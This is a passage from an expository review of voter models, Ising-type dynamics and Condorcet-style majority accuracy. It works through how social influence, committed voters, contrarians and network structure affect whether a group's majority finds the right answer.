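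A single curve cannot describe this rule because a voter's response depends on their current vote. Suppose three of four neighbours vote +1 and a voter asks two, possibly the same neighbour twice. A voter at −1 switches with probability 9/16, while a voter at +1 stays with probability 15/16. In a large, fully mixed group with a share a of correct votes, the share of voters who switch to the correct answer is (1 − a)a² and the share who switch away is a(1 − a)². The net gain in correct votes is a(1 − a)(2a − 1), so whichever side is ahead grows until everyone agrees.

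Asking three neighbours instead of two makes no difference to this average. *Universality of noise-induced transitions in nonlinear voter models* (Llabrés, San Miguel and Toral, 2025) makes the chance of switching a power of the share of neighbours who disagree, and finds the same equation for powers 2 and 3. With three neighbours, the rates of switching in the two directions fall by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change.

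*Ordering-disordering dynamics of the q-voter model under random external bias* (2025) gives these voters evidence of their own by letting a voter sometimes ignore the neighbours and vote +1 with a fixed probability s. If s is above one half, this acts much like the field in the Ising model. Jędrzejewski and Mendes (2026), in *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics*, review q-voter models that behave differently depending on whether everyone acts independently some of the time or some people do so all the time. But the two versions give the same average vote in a large, fully mixed group if a voter's new vote does not depend on the old one, as in the voter model, the noisy majority-vote model and Glauber dynamics.

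### What universality means

The noisy majority-vote model on the square grid has no energy function, yet it behaves like the Ising model near its critical point. Yu puts the critical noise at 0.07518. Below this value, a large group can hold a lasting majority. As the noise ε rises towards it, the magnetisation falls to zero in proportion to (0.07518 − ε)^(1/8). The power 1/8 is a critical exponent, and it means that the gap between the noise and its critical value must shrink by a factor of 256 for the magnetisation to halve. Two more exponents describe how the fluctuations of the vote and the distance over which votes are correlated increase near the critical point. All three exponents have the same values as in the Ising model on a grid.

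Close to the critical point, groups of agreeing voters come in all sizes. The behaviour of the largest groups depends very little on how one person responds to four neighbours, and much more on the number of dimensions and the symmetry between the two answers. Physicists call this universality. Godrèche and Picco report that every critical rule in the two-parameter family shares the Ising exponents except the voter model, where a slight change in the rule takes a large group of voters from no lasting majority straight to unanimity.

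The evidence for the noisy majority-vote model comes from simulations, some of which had found exponents that differed from the Ising model's on several lattices other than the square one. Yu later simulated eleven lattices and obtained Ising exponents on all of them. Yu traced the disagreement to inaccurate values of the critical noise, since an error of 0.1% in the noise can shift one of the estimates by 8%. Chatelain (2022), in *Finite-Size Scaling of the majority-voter model above the upper critical dimension*, found agreement with the Ising model in two to seven dimensions. *Phase transitions in the majority-vote model with two types of noises* (2015) reports that the exponents also stay the same when a second source of noise makes voters sometimes decide independently.

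Systems with the same exponents can have different critical points. On Yu's eleven lattices the critical noise ranges from 0.004 to 0.109, so at a noise of 0.05 a lasting majority is possible on only some of them. Muslim (2026), in *Topology-dependent criticality in triplet majority-rule dynamics with collective reversal on quenched networks*, found a similar pattern when people met in groups of three and adopted the majority view. The critical point depended on the network and shifted most where a person's contacts also knew one another, while the exponents stayed close to those of a fully mixed group.

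The exponents also contain no information about accuracy. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave every exponent unchanged. A group that always settles on the right answer can therefore have the same exponents as one that always settles on the wrong answer, or one whose majority is no more accurate than a coin toss.

### Effort, speed and accuracy

*Speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision making* (Reina, Njougouo and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that does distinguish between a better and a worse option, and that also connects the voter model to majority dynamics. It considers groups such as insects choosing a nest site or robots choosing a path. If the worse option has a fraction Q of the better one's quality, its supporters voice it Q times as often as the better option's supporters voice theirs.

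Each member responds to the share x of voiced votes that favour the better option. If x is above one half, the chance of choosing that option is

½ + ½(2x − 1)^α

and below one half the curve is the mirror image. The number α is the pooling error, which is larger when members put less effort into collecting and counting votes. At α = 0 they follow the majority of what they hear, and at α = 1 they copy one voiced vote at random. Above 1, the curve becomes flatter in the middle and their choices approach coin tosses.

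In a large, fully mixed group with Q = 0.9, the outcome depends on α as follows:

| Pooling error | Where the group ends up |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | Everyone agrees, on either option, depending on the start |
| 0.9 to 1.11 | Everyone agrees on the better option, wherever they start |
| Above 1.11 | The group stays divided |

The lower limit is Q. Suppose a small share a supports the better option and everyone else supports the worse one. The supporters of the better option are louder, so they account for about a/Q of the votes that others hear. Near zero the response curve has slope α, so about αa/Q of those who reconsider choose the better option. Its support grows if this share is greater than a, which happens when α is greater than Q. The same argument, applied when almost everyone supports the better option, gives the upper limit, 1/Q.

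Reina and colleagues also simulated 500 fully connected agents, of whom 100 supported the better option at the start. When α was below 0.9, the group unanimously chose the worse one. More careful counting therefore made the group more likely to keep its initial error. It also produced agreement faster, so there was a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

Sparse networks were often more accurate than dense ones. In networks with a few highly connected members, reducing the number of such members improved accuracy but slightly slowed the decision. On rings where each member heard only a few neighbours, decisions were both fast and accurate, so the trade-off between speed and accuracy does not always hold.

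The voter model does so well here because supporters of the better option speak up more often throughout the discussion. Members have no private signals, but this difference keeps providing new evidence. If supporters of both options spoke equally often, the only evidence would be in the starting votes. A large, fully mixed group that started 60% right would then almost always end up right under majority dynamics, but only 60% of the time in the voter model. But with Q = 0.9 and a start of 20% right, majority dynamics would lead to the wrong answer and the voter model almost certainly to the right one.

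## Does an Ising-like electorate find the right answer?

Majority accuracy in the Ising model is easiest to calculate for a fully mixed group, a version that physicists call the Curie-Weiss model. Let M be the vote margin, which is the number of right votes minus the number of wrong ones. Each pair of voters contributes (K/n)sᵢsⱼ to the exponent in the Boltzmann formula, where K is the total coupling, and over all pairs these terms add up to KM²/(2n) minus a constant. The probability of a pattern of votes is therefore proportional to

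exp(KM²/(2n) + hM)

and depends only on the margin.

### Below the critical point

Many patterns share the same margin, so the probability of a margin is the expression above times the number of patterns that produce it. When M is small compared with n, that number is proportional to exp(−M²/(2n)), the bell curve of n coin tosses. Multiplying the two makes the probability of a margin M proportional to

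exp(−(1 − K)M²/(2n) + hM)

If K is below 1, this is another bell curve, with mean nh/(1 − K) and variance n/(1 − K). The majority is right when M is positive, so for a small field

majority accuracy ≈ Φ(h√n / √(1 − K))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Raising K raises majority accuracy.

The same result looks different when we write it in terms of how good the voters are after influencing each other. Their magnetisation is m = h/(1 − K), and each is right with probability (1 + m)/2. Substituting m for h gives

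majority accuracy ≈ Φ(m√(n(1 − K)))

and now raising K lowers majority accuracy. Whether influence seems to help therefore depends on what we hold constant. It raises majority accuracy if we hold private evidence constant, and lowers it if we hold individual accuracy constant.

In a group of 1,001 voters with h = 0.02 and no influence on one another, each voter is right 51% of the time and the majority is right 74% of the time. With K = 0.75, these figures rise to 54% and 90%. But if 1,001 independent voters were each right 54% of the time, their majority would be right 99% of the time. Influence therefore improves this group's decisions, but they are still worse than those of an independent group with equally accurate members.

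The gap between 90% and 99% comes from correlation between votes. The variance of the vote share is 1/(1 − K) times what it would be for independent votes, so the effective number of votes is n(1 − K), here about 250. The correlation between any two voters is about 0.003, too small to detect by watching a single pair. For larger fields, *Supermajority Sentiment Detection with External Influence in Large Social Networks* (Tong and Negi, 2017) gives a formula that implies an effective number of n(1 − K + Km²), so the loss shrinks as the majority grows.

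### Where the gain comes from

Voters with the same evidence can go from 74% to 90% accuracy just by watching each other, because each redraw of the noise gives them new evidence. Without influence, each voter's latest evidence replaces the previous evidence, so the group loses everything it learned earlier.

When voters influence each other, some of the old evidence survives in the votes they see. A round is the time in which each voter reconsiders once on average. While the majority is small, evidence from t rounds ago counts in the current vote with a weight of about exp(−(1 − K)t). At K = 0.75, this weight takes four rounds to fall to 37%, and the resulting majority is as accurate as a single count of 4,004 independent votes, which is four rounds' worth. Influence would be unnecessary if someone recorded the votes of an uninfluenced group. Adding up ten rounds of those votes would give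 the right answer 98% of the time.

Jurors who heard one trial cannot gain in this way. Suppose each has a fixed signal that is right 51% of the time, all signals are equally good, and nobody had a reason to favour either answer beforehand. Each signal multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.51/0.49. Someone who could see all 1,001 signals should therefore choose the answer that more of them support, and *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no other rule makes fewer errors. The jurors' final votes can depend only on these signals and on chance, so no discussion can raise majority accuracy above the 74% that a direct count of the signals achieves.

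The cap is a little higher if signals differ in strength and people know how strong their own signal is, because discussion can then give strong signals more weight. If strengths follow the logistic distribution that reproduces Glauber's rule, the best possible pooling would be right 77% of the time, still far short of 90%.

Ordinary influence does not produce even this small gain. When voters with fixed logistic signals first vote on their own evidence, then reconsider one at a time in a fully mixed group, the first majority always wins, whatever the value of K. If the first count favours the true answer, the group pulls everyone towards it, so only voters on the wrong side can switch and the lead can only grow. The same holds if the first count favours the false answer. Majority accuracy therefore stays at 74%, although individual accuracy rises to about 54% at K = 0.75, much as it does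 with redrawn noise.

That gives three groups of 1,001 voters who are individually about equally good:

| Voters who are each right about 54% of the time | Effective number of votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,001 | 99% |
| K = 0.75, noise redrawn at each vote | about 250 | 90% |
| K = 0.75, signals fixed | about 60 | 74% |

Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, prove that the majority is nearly always right if every voter's accuracy is a fixed distance above one half and every voter's effect is small. A voter's effect is the chance that the majority is right when this voter is right, minus the chance that it is right when this voter is wrong. In the three groups above, a voter's effect is about 0.1, 2 and 8 percentage points, and the paper's bound guarantees majority accuracies of about 99%, 86% and 50%. A voter can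 have a large effect without persuading anyone. Häggström and colleagues give the example of someone who always votes for the favourite in the polls.

### Above the critical point

The formulas so far fail when K reaches 1, because the bell curve for the margin becomes infinitely wide. In *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, Kirsch finds that, with no field, the winning side's average lead is about √(2n/(π(1 − K))) when K is below 1 and proportional to n when K is above 1. For 1,001 voters, the average lead is about 50 votes at K = 0.75 and about 660 at K = 1.2.

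In Kirsch's model, voters have no correct answer to find. Kirsch uses it to work out how many votes each country should have in a body such as the Council of the European Union if its representative follows the national majority. The fair weight grows with the square root of the population below the critical point and with the population above it. *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (2025) estimates the coupling from observed votes to help set these weights.

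Other work on fully mixed electorates shows that strong coupling can make a result look better without making it more accurate. Tong and Negi consider a pollster who surveys everyone but sometimes records the wrong vote. With no field and K below 1, the race is so close that the pollster may name the wrong winner however large the group is. With K above 1, this risk falls to zero as the group grows. Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, let voters rank three candidates. Without influence, a large electorate has almost a 9% chance of producing a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This chance falls to zero as the coupling approaches its critical value. Coupling makes the majority clearer in the first study and more consistent in the second, but with no field the majority is as likely to favour one side as the other.

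A field breaks this tie. Reversing every vote in a pattern leaves the coupling term unchanged, since M² is the same, but changes the field term from hM to −hM. The original pattern is therefore exp(2hM) times as likely as the reversed one. If the majority settles at a magnetisation of about m, the Boltzmann distribution favours the right side by a factor of about exp(2nhm). With 1,001 voters, K = 1.2 and the same weak field of 0.02, the odds are hundreds of billions to one. Tong and Negi state the general result that, with any nonzero field, the vote share of a large group in equilibrium concentrates on a single value.

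A real group may never reach equilibrium, though. To find out when a wrong majority can hold, write its magnetisation as −b, with b positive. The mean-field equation m = tanh(Km + h) then becomes

h = Kb − artanh(b)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. As b increases from zero, the right-hand side first rises and then falls. If h is larger than the peak, the equation has no solution and every wrong majority collapses. The peak is where the slope K − 1/(1 − b²) equals zero, at b = √(1 − 1/K). The largest field that a wrong majority can survive is therefore

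K√(1 − 1/K) − artanh(√(1 − 1/K))

The last column below converts this field into the accuracy of a voter who sees nobody else's vote.

| Total coupling K | Largest field a wrong majority survives | Accuracy of such voters on their own |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.056 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.208 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.533 | 74% |
| 3 | 1.303 | 93% |

At K = 2, voters who would each be right 70% of the time on their own can get stuck with only 7% of them right. This happens only if at least 73% of them are wrong at the outset, perhaps because of a false rumour or because the facts changed after everyone had agreed. If fewer are wrong, as when voters start from their own evidence, the group tends to correct itself.

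A trapped group eventually escapes, when enough people happen to switch at about the same time. The average wait grows exponentially with the number of voters. den Hollander and Jovanovski (2019), in *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph*, give the formula for a slightly different updating rule with the same equilibrium. Adapted to Glauber's rule, it implies that a group with K = 2 and 70% accurate voters needs about 200 rounds if it has 101 members, and tens of trillions of rounds if it has 1,001. Chance events average out in large groups, which is Condorcet's reason for trusting them, but here it keeps them trapped for longer because escape depends on chance.

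The trap also exists when each voter sees only some of the others. Den Hollander and Jovanovski prove that the wait grows at the same exponential rate when each pair of voters is linked at random with some fixed probability, provided the total coupling per voter is the same. Their result covers only dense networks, in which each voter's number of neighbours grows in proportion to the size of the group.

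Two stable outcomes also appear in models with other rules. *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model* (2011) describes a forecasting game by Curty and Marsili in which some people use their own information and others herd. Once there are enough herders, either all of them forecast correctly or none does. *Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making* (2023) uses a best-of-n model like the one by Reina and colleagues, and finds that chance fluctuations can push a group with two stable outcomes towards the worse option. This happens more often when the options are close in quality, which corresponds to a weak field.

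### Do groups do best at the critical point?

Several researchers have suggested that a group makes its best decisions at or near the critical point. Carbone and Giannoccaro (2015), in *Model of human collective decision-making in complex environments*, simulated groups of six people making twelve yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depended on some of the others, and each member knew roughly half of what determined the group's payoff. Members switched their choices according to Glauber's rule, but faster if they expected to gain from the switch. The group then settled each choice by majority.

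Without influence, the groups did badly. Their payoff rose steeply around K = 1, where members began to agree, and the rise was sharper in groups of 12 and 24. Very strong influence made the groups settle too soon and lowered their payoff again. Carbone and Giannoccaro conclude that a group's "superior intelligence" emerges at the critical threshold. *The Human Group Optimizer (HGO)* (2016) turns the model into a search algorithm and also links group intelligence to the critical threshold.

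The simulations support a weaker claim, that performance starts to improve around the critical point. Groups of six still did well at K = 3, and Carbone and Giannoccaro report a clear decline at K = 6. Agreement was not a sign of intelligence, since members who knew almost nothing also agreed strongly, having only each other to follow. The groups were also searching through 4,096 combinations rather than answering one question, and influence helped them leave combinations that looked good only to someone with partial knowledge.

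In the fully mixed Ising model at equilibrium, majority accuracy on a single question with a true answer keeps rising with the coupling K until the vote is unanimous, with no peak at the critical point. The odds that a majority with margin |M| is right are exp(2h|M|), which do not depend on K. Stronger coupling raises accuracy because it makes large margins more likely.

A peak appears when time is short. Suppose again that 1,001 voters with h = 0.02 first vote on their own evidence and then reconsider. While the lead is small, each round changes the magnetisation by about (K − 1)m + h, plus chance variation with variance 2/n. This gives the following approximate majority accuracies:

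| Total coupling K | After 10 rounds | In equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 81% |
| 0.75 | 88% | 90% |
| 1 | 94% | 99.9% |
| 1.2 | 92% | above 99.9% |
| 2 | 81% | above 99.9% |

The group forgets evidence too quickly below the critical point. Above it, the group settles on an answer before much evidence has arrived, and the equilibrium figures are no longer relevant. At K = 1.2, a wrong majority would last more than six million rounds on average.

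We can also calculate how often a group above the critical point settles on the right side to begin with. It tips towards the wrong side if its magnetisation falls far enough below −h/(K − 1), the point at which the field and the group's own pull balance. The first vote is on average hK/(K − 1) above this point, with variance 1/n. Later chance variation matters less and less as the lead grows, and adds 1/(n(K − 1)) to the variance. Dividing the average distance by the standard deviation gives

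accuracy of the first settled majority ≈ Φ(h√n × √(K/(K − 1)))

provided K is not too close to 1. This is 94% at K = 1.2 and 81% at K = 2. As K grows without limit, it falls to 74%, because everyone simply joins whichever side won the first vote. Very strong influence therefore leaves majority accuracy where it was without any influence, even though the final vote is nearly unanimous.

In *Quantifying the impact of network structure on speed and accuracy*, Daniels and Romanczuk (2019) found a similar peak in simulations. Each of the 200 members of a network had a continuous leaning towards one side instead of a vote. All members received the same weak signal, along with separate noise for each member that was 50 times as strong in the model's units. The signal stopped after a tenth of the simulation, and the group then had to hold on to the answer. Accuracy was highest near the coupling at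 which a lasting consensus first becomes possible, because the group moved most slowly there and so averaged the noise over the longest time. Faster groups were less accurate, and among networks that took equally long to decide, the shape of the network made little difference to accuracy.

The advantage of the critical point thus depends on evidence that keeps arriving and on a deadline. In a fully mixed group with fixed signals, the first majority always wins, so all coupling strengths do equally well. With redrawn noise and unlimited time, stronger coupling is always better in theory, but a large group would have to wait too long to benefit from it.

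It also depends on the evidence being good. Near the critical point a group is most sensitive to small influences, whether or not they point towards the truth. *Phase Transitions and Criticality in the Collective Behavior of Animals* (2022), a review, rejects the simple view that "criticality is best" for this reason. A school of fish spreads an alarm fastest at the critical point, but where predators are rare most alarms are false, so the school may do better some distance from that point. The review also notes that resisting change can help. A swarm of bees that commits firmly to one nest site avoids splitting in two, but risks being stuck with the worse site.

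If the evidence is misleading, so that h is −0.02 instead of 0.02, the same formulas give each of the 1,001 voters a 49% chance of being right without influence, and the majority a 26% chance. After ten rounds at the critical point, the majority's chance falls to about 6%.

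## What if voters copy one another and a few never change their minds?

Every voter in the Ising model has some evidence besides the neighbours' votes. On a technical question, many people have no such evidence and go by what others think. The group's evidence must then come from a few members with fixed views, such as experts, activists or party leaders. Dan Braha and Marcus de Aguiar worked out how accurate the majority of such a group is, using the voter model with committed voters, who never change sides but whom others copy.

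In *Dynamical Response of Networks under External Perturbations* (2007), Chinellato, de Aguiar and colleagues had already solved this model for the vote count, but they did not consider which side was right. In *A Conjecture on Group Decision Accuracy in Voter Networks* (2024), Braha and de Aguiar conjectured that the majority of a very large group of this kind is more accurate than a single member. They proved this in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025). In 2026 they extended the result to smaller groups and added contrarians and networks.

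### One update at a time

Suppose n free voters can change their minds, while a₁ committed voters always support the true answer and a₂ always support the false one. At each step, one free voter picks one of the other n − 1 + a₁ + a₂ people at random, free or committed, and adopts that person's vote. After many steps, the group holds its vote, and only the free voters are counted.

If k free voters are currently right, the next step raises k by one when a wrong voter reconsiders and copies someone who is right. This has probability

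(n − k)/n × (k + a₁)/(n − 1 + a₁ + a₂)

The step lowers k by one when a right voter copies someone who is wrong, with probability

k/n × (n − k + a₂)/(n − 1 + a₁ + a₂)

In one example, there are three free voters, three voters committed to the truth and two committed against it. If the number of free voters who are right is one, that number rises with probability 2/3 × 4/7 = 8/21 and falls with probability 1/3 × 4/7 = 4/21. Otherwise it stays the same.

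### The long-run vote count

The count moves by at most one at each step, so in the long run it must go from k to k + 1 exactly as often as it goes back. This is the detailed balance condition from the Ising model, applied to the count instead of the full pattern of votes. It gives

P(k + 1)/P(k) = (n − k)(k + a₁) / ((k + 1)(n − k − 1 + a₂))

For the three free voters, these ratios are 9/4, 4/3 and 5/6. The probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 right votes are therefore 4/35, 9/35, 12/35 and 10/35, and the majority is right with probability 22/35, about 0.63.

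For any n, multiplying the ratios gives the beta-binomial distribution. The same distribution arises if the free voters line up and choose in turn. The first copies a random committed voter, and each later one copies a random person among the committed voters and those earlier in the line. All three are then right with probability 3/5 × 4/6 × 5/7, which is 10/35 again.

Another way is to imagine that the electorate has a shared mood V, a number between 0 and 1. V is drawn at random from a beta distribution, which can be bell-shaped or U-shaped depending on a₁ and a₂, and each voter is then independently right with probability V. This is the same as the first section's case where some questions are easier than others, except that the variation here comes from copying. In a very large group, the share of right votes is close to V.

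Individual accuracy is a₁/(a₁ + a₂), and the correlation between any two free voters is 1/(a₁ + a₂ + 1). Neither depends on the number of free voters.

### Three against two

With three committed voters for the truth and two against, individual accuracy is 0.6 and the pairwise correlation is 1/6. The effective number of votes cannot exceed 6, one more than the number of committed voters. The table compares the copying group with one whose members copy only the committed voters, so they are also right 60% of the time but independently of one another.

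| Free voters | Majority accuracy if they copy everyone | Majority accuracy if they copy only committed voters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 11 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Very many | 0.6875 | 1 |

The limit 0.6875 is the chance that V exceeds one half. Braha and de Aguiar write this chance using the regularised incomplete beta function. For whole numbers of committed voters, it equals the chance that a₁ + a₂ − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than a₁ heads. In this case, the chance of fewer than three heads in four tosses is 11/16.

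Adding committed voters in the same ratio makes the group more accurate. Six committed voters against four give a limiting accuracy of 0.75, thirty against twenty give 0.92, and three hundred against two hundred give a value very close to 1. Braha and de Aguiar note that Condorcet's theorem reappears when there are many committed voters, because free voters mostly follow them and hardly affect each other's accuracy.

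A wide margin in the copying group is weak evidence that the winning side is right. Suppose neither answer was more likely beforehand, and three committed voters back the right answer while two back the wrong one. A result of 61 to 40 then makes the odds 3 to 2 that the winning side is right. The same result from independent voters with an accuracy of 0.6 would make the odds about 5,000 to 1. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, found independently that the spread of the vote share depends on the number of committed voters, not on the size of the population. With one committed voter on each side, every possible vote count is equally likely.

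### Does copying enhance accuracy?

The 2024 paper describes interaction between voters as enhancing the group's accuracy, and the 2025 paper describes weak signals as "amplified at the group level". Both compare the majority with a single voter from the same group. Neither claims that the majority is more accurate at every group size, and it is less accurate when there are two free voters, three voters committed to the right answer and two committed to the wrong one. Each free voter is then right 60% of the time, but a majority of the free voters is right only when both are, which happens 40% of the time.

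Ties cause this failure. Braha and de Aguiar prove that when the number of free voters is odd and at least three, the majority is more accurate than an individual voter if individual accuracy exceeds one half. Suppose the majority is right and k of the n voters are wrong. A randomly chosen voter is right with probability 1 − k/n, so the majority does better by k/n. In the mirror-image result, k voters are right and the majority is wrong, so the majority does worse by k/n. The majority is therefore more accurate if each result with a right majority is more likely than its mirror image. In the beta-binomial distribution, the ratio of the two probabilities is a product of factors (a₁ + j)/(a₂ + j), with j running from k to n − k − 1, and every factor is above 1 when a₁ exceeds a₂.

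The same argument works for the Ising model at equilibrium on any network with a positive field, because right results are also more likely than their mirror images there. It does not work for every kind of correlated voting, as the last row of the table in the first section shows.

The majority's gain over a single member, from 0.6 to 0.69, comes from counting the votes, and copying makes it smaller. If the free voters heard only the committed voters, each would still be right 60% of the time, but the majority would be far more accurate. Braha and de Aguiar prove that copying lowers majority accuracy in every such group of three or more, again with an odd number of voters and more committed voters for the truth than against it. They call this an aggregation failure. The majority is usually wrong when the shared mood V falls below one half, and there is little accuracy left to gain when V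 rises well above 0.6.

The answer also depends on whether the committed voters lean towards the truth:

| Who decides | Three for the truth, two against | Two for the truth, three against |
|---|---|---|
| One free voter | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Majority of a very large group that copies everyone | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Majority of a very large group that hears only committed voters | 1 | 0 |
| Majority of voters who toss coins | 0.50 | 0.50 |

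Copying helps a group that would otherwise have to guess, provided the committed voters lean the right way. It also protects a group from misleading committed voters, because it reduces their influence on the result. The model fixes which way the committed voters lean, which makes a group without copying look unusually good. Suppose instead that each of five committed voters is independently right with probability 0.6. A very large group that listens only to them would be right 68% of the time, because a majority of the five is sometimes wrong. A group that copies everyone would be right 64% of the time, so copying still lowers accuracy, but by about five percentage points instead of 31.

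All these figures describe the long run, which can take a very long time to reach. By Chinellato and colleagues' formula, the effect of the starting votes takes about (n − 1 + a₁ + a₂)/(a₁ + a₂) rounds to fall to 37% of its initial size. With five committed voters, that is 21 rounds for 101 free voters and 200,000 rounds for a million. If a million voters choose their starting votes by coin toss, their majority is right only about 50.3% of the time after 100 rounds, because each voter copies a committed voter about once in 200,000 tries.

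### Why copying differs from the Ising model

In the earlier example with 1,001 Ising voters, influence raised individual accuracy from 51% to 54%. Copying leaves it unchanged. In the long run, a free voter's chance p of being right must equal the average chance among the people that voter might copy:

p = (a₁ + (n − 1)p) / (n − 1 + a₁ + a₂)

The solution is a₁/(a₁ + a₂), regardless of the number of free voters. A Glauber voter adds the neighbours' votes to private evidence, but a copier who listens to a neighbour misses a chance to listen to a committed voter.

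We can compare the two rules directly when the votes are close to evenly split. The S-curve in Glauber's formula is then nearly straight, and a copier's expected vote is Km + h, as in the Ising model, with

K = (n − 1)/(n − 1 + a₁ + a₂) and h = (a₁ − a₂)/(n − 1 + a₁ + a₂)

Chinellato and colleagues give the equivalent match for a network and state that it holds for weak fields and high temperatures. With 101 free voters and three committed voters against two, the coupling K is 0.95 and the field h is 0.0095. Adding free voters raises K and lowers h, but h/(1 − K) stays at 0.2 and individual accuracy stays at 0.6. The previous section showed that stronger coupling lowers majority accuracy when individual accuracy is constant, as it is with copying.

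The copying and Ising models no longer match closely when most voters agree. If all the other free voters are right, a copier in this group votes for the truth with probability 0.98, while a Glauber voter with the same K and h does so with probability 0.87. K stays below 1 however large the group is, so the committed voters always pull the average vote back towards their lean. An Ising group above the critical point can have two stable majorities. A copying group can also stay near unanimity for a long time if its committed voters have very little influence, but only because they pull the average back weakly.

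### Contrarians

Some people react against the views they hear. Braha and de Aguiar account for this by having a voter copy the chosen person with probability r and otherwise take the opposite side. When r is above one half, this is equivalent to tossing a fair coin with probability 2(1 − r) and copying the rest of the time.

The coin tosses have the same long-run effect as adding equal numbers of committed voters to the two sides. The number added to each side is

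(1 − r)(n − 1 + a₁ + a₂) / (2r − 1)

which grows with the size of the group. If r = 0.99 and there are again three committed voters for the truth and two against, this gives:

| Free voters | Committed voters added to each side | Individual accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1.1 | 0.570 | 0.65 |
| 1,001 | 10.3 | 0.520 | 0.58 |
| 10,001 | 102 | 0.502 | 0.53 |
| 1,000,001 | 10,204 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

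In the last row, the contest is effectively 10,207 against 10,206. The correct side's expected lead, as a share of the votes, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while random swings shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. Majority accuracy therefore tends to one half for any fixed r between one half and 1. If voters copied only the committed voters, with the same small chance of taking the opposite side, each would be right 59.8% of the time and a very large majority would be right almost always.

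Braha and de Aguiar describe full conformity, r = 1, as a tipping point because it is the only value of r above one half at which a very large copying group still does better than guessing. The comparison assumes unlimited time. A million voters can build up a lead over hundreds of thousands of rounds when r = 1, but when r = 0.99 a lead fades in about 50 rounds, long before so few committed voters can add much to it.

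The collapse caused by contrarians also depends on the number of committed voters staying fixed as the electorate grows. Suppose instead that the two committed groups grow with it, at 3% and 2% of the number of free voters. With r = 0.99, individual accuracy then stays at about 0.57, the effective number of votes is about n/15, and majority accuracy tends to 1.

### What changes on a network?

So far every free voter could copy every other free voter. Now suppose that each has d free neighbours on average but can still copy any committed voter. In a fully mixed group of 501 free voters and five committed ones, a free voter can copy 505 people, five of whom are committed. A free voter with eight free neighbours can copy only 13 people, and five of them are committed.

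For a network whose links are placed at random, Braha and de Aguiar account for this by multiplying a₁ and a₂ by (n − 1)/d and then using the formulas for a fully mixed group. With 501 voters and eight neighbours each, the factor is 62.5, so three committed voters against two count as 187.5 against 125. Majority accuracy rises from about 0.69 in a fully mixed group to above 0.99, while individual accuracy stays at 0.6. Removing links between free voters helps because each free voter then hears the committed voters more often.

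Braha and de Aguiar cancelled this gain in their simulations by reducing the committed voters' influence in proportion, so that they could study the shape of the network separately. They used 501 free voters with about eight neighbours each and varied r from 0.8 to 1. For each value of r, they let the votes settle for 1,000 rounds and then took 1,000 samples, ten rounds apart. They repeated this on 1,000 networks of each random type, and 1,000 times on the ring, which has a fixed shape. The committed voters had one of three strengths, given below as the equivalent numbers of committed voters in a fully mixed group. A fraction means that voters consult a committed voter less often than they consult one another.

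| Committed voters for and against the truth | Correlation at r = 1 | Majority accuracy at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 2.5 and 1 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 5 and 2 | 0.13 | 0.89 |

These are the values for a fully mixed group, and individual accuracy is 0.71 in every row. Random networks gave very similar values. Scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many more neighbours than most people, had higher correlations and less accurate majorities. Rings and small-world networks, which are rings with some links moved to random places, had lower correlations and more accurate majorities. Braha and de Aguiar also checked the two general comparisons on all four shapes with the strongest committed voters. In each case, the majority was more accurate than a single voter but less accurate than a majority of voters who heard only the committed voters.

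Hubs do harm because many people copy them, so a hub's mistake reaches many voters. Carro, Toral and San Miguel (2016), in *The noisy voter model on complex networks*, studied a similar model with random changes of vote instead of committed voters. They found that when some voters have more neighbours than others, the vote count varies more but its average stays the same. When random changes are rare, the effect is the same as dividing their rate by a factor equal to the average of the squared number of neighbours divided by the square of the average number. If the same factor applies to committed voters and equals 2, then five committed voters against two have the same effect as 2.5 against one. Majority accuracy would fall from 0.89 to 0.82, while individual accuracy would stay at 0.71.

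Chinellato and colleagues found that the simple rescaling also worked well on a scale-free network. But their committed voters counted as about 82 on each side, against 100 free voters, and hubs make little difference when outside influence is that strong. Carro and colleagues likewise find that the shape of the network stops mattering when random changes are very frequent. It also stops mattering when they are extremely rare, because the group is then nearly unanimous on any network.

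Rings do better than fully mixed groups because mistakes stay local. Mobilia and colleagues worked out a simple case in which two committed voters with opposite views sit at random places on a large ring, and every other voter copies only their two neighbours. The committed voters split the ring into two stretches. Each stretch eventually has a single boundary between the two opinions, which wanders back and forth independently of the boundary in the other stretch. Their formula for the vote share implies a correlation of 2/9 between two randomly chosen voters, compared with 1/3 in a fully mixed group, so the effective number of votes rises from 3 to 4.5.

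Long-range links reduce this independence. In Braha and de Aguiar's small-world networks, the advantage over random networks was largest when they moved 1% of the links and shrank steadily as they raised that share to 20%.

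## Which networks preserve a correct majority when everyone follows the neighbours?

In the copying group, committed voters supplied evidence throughout the voting. Suppose instead that everyone has a fixed signal, votes on it once, and from then on adopts the majority vote among their neighbours. On any network, these voters, like the jurors who heard one trial, can at best preserve the accuracy of a direct count of their first votes.

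*Zero-temperature Glauber dynamics on Z^d* (2008) describes the physical counterpart of this voting process, in which a hot magnet in an external field suddenly drops to zero temperature as the field disappears. The field biases the starting spins and then stops acting, just as the voters here stop consulting their evidence. In the random-field model, by contrast, each voter keeps weighing a personal field against the neighbours' votes.

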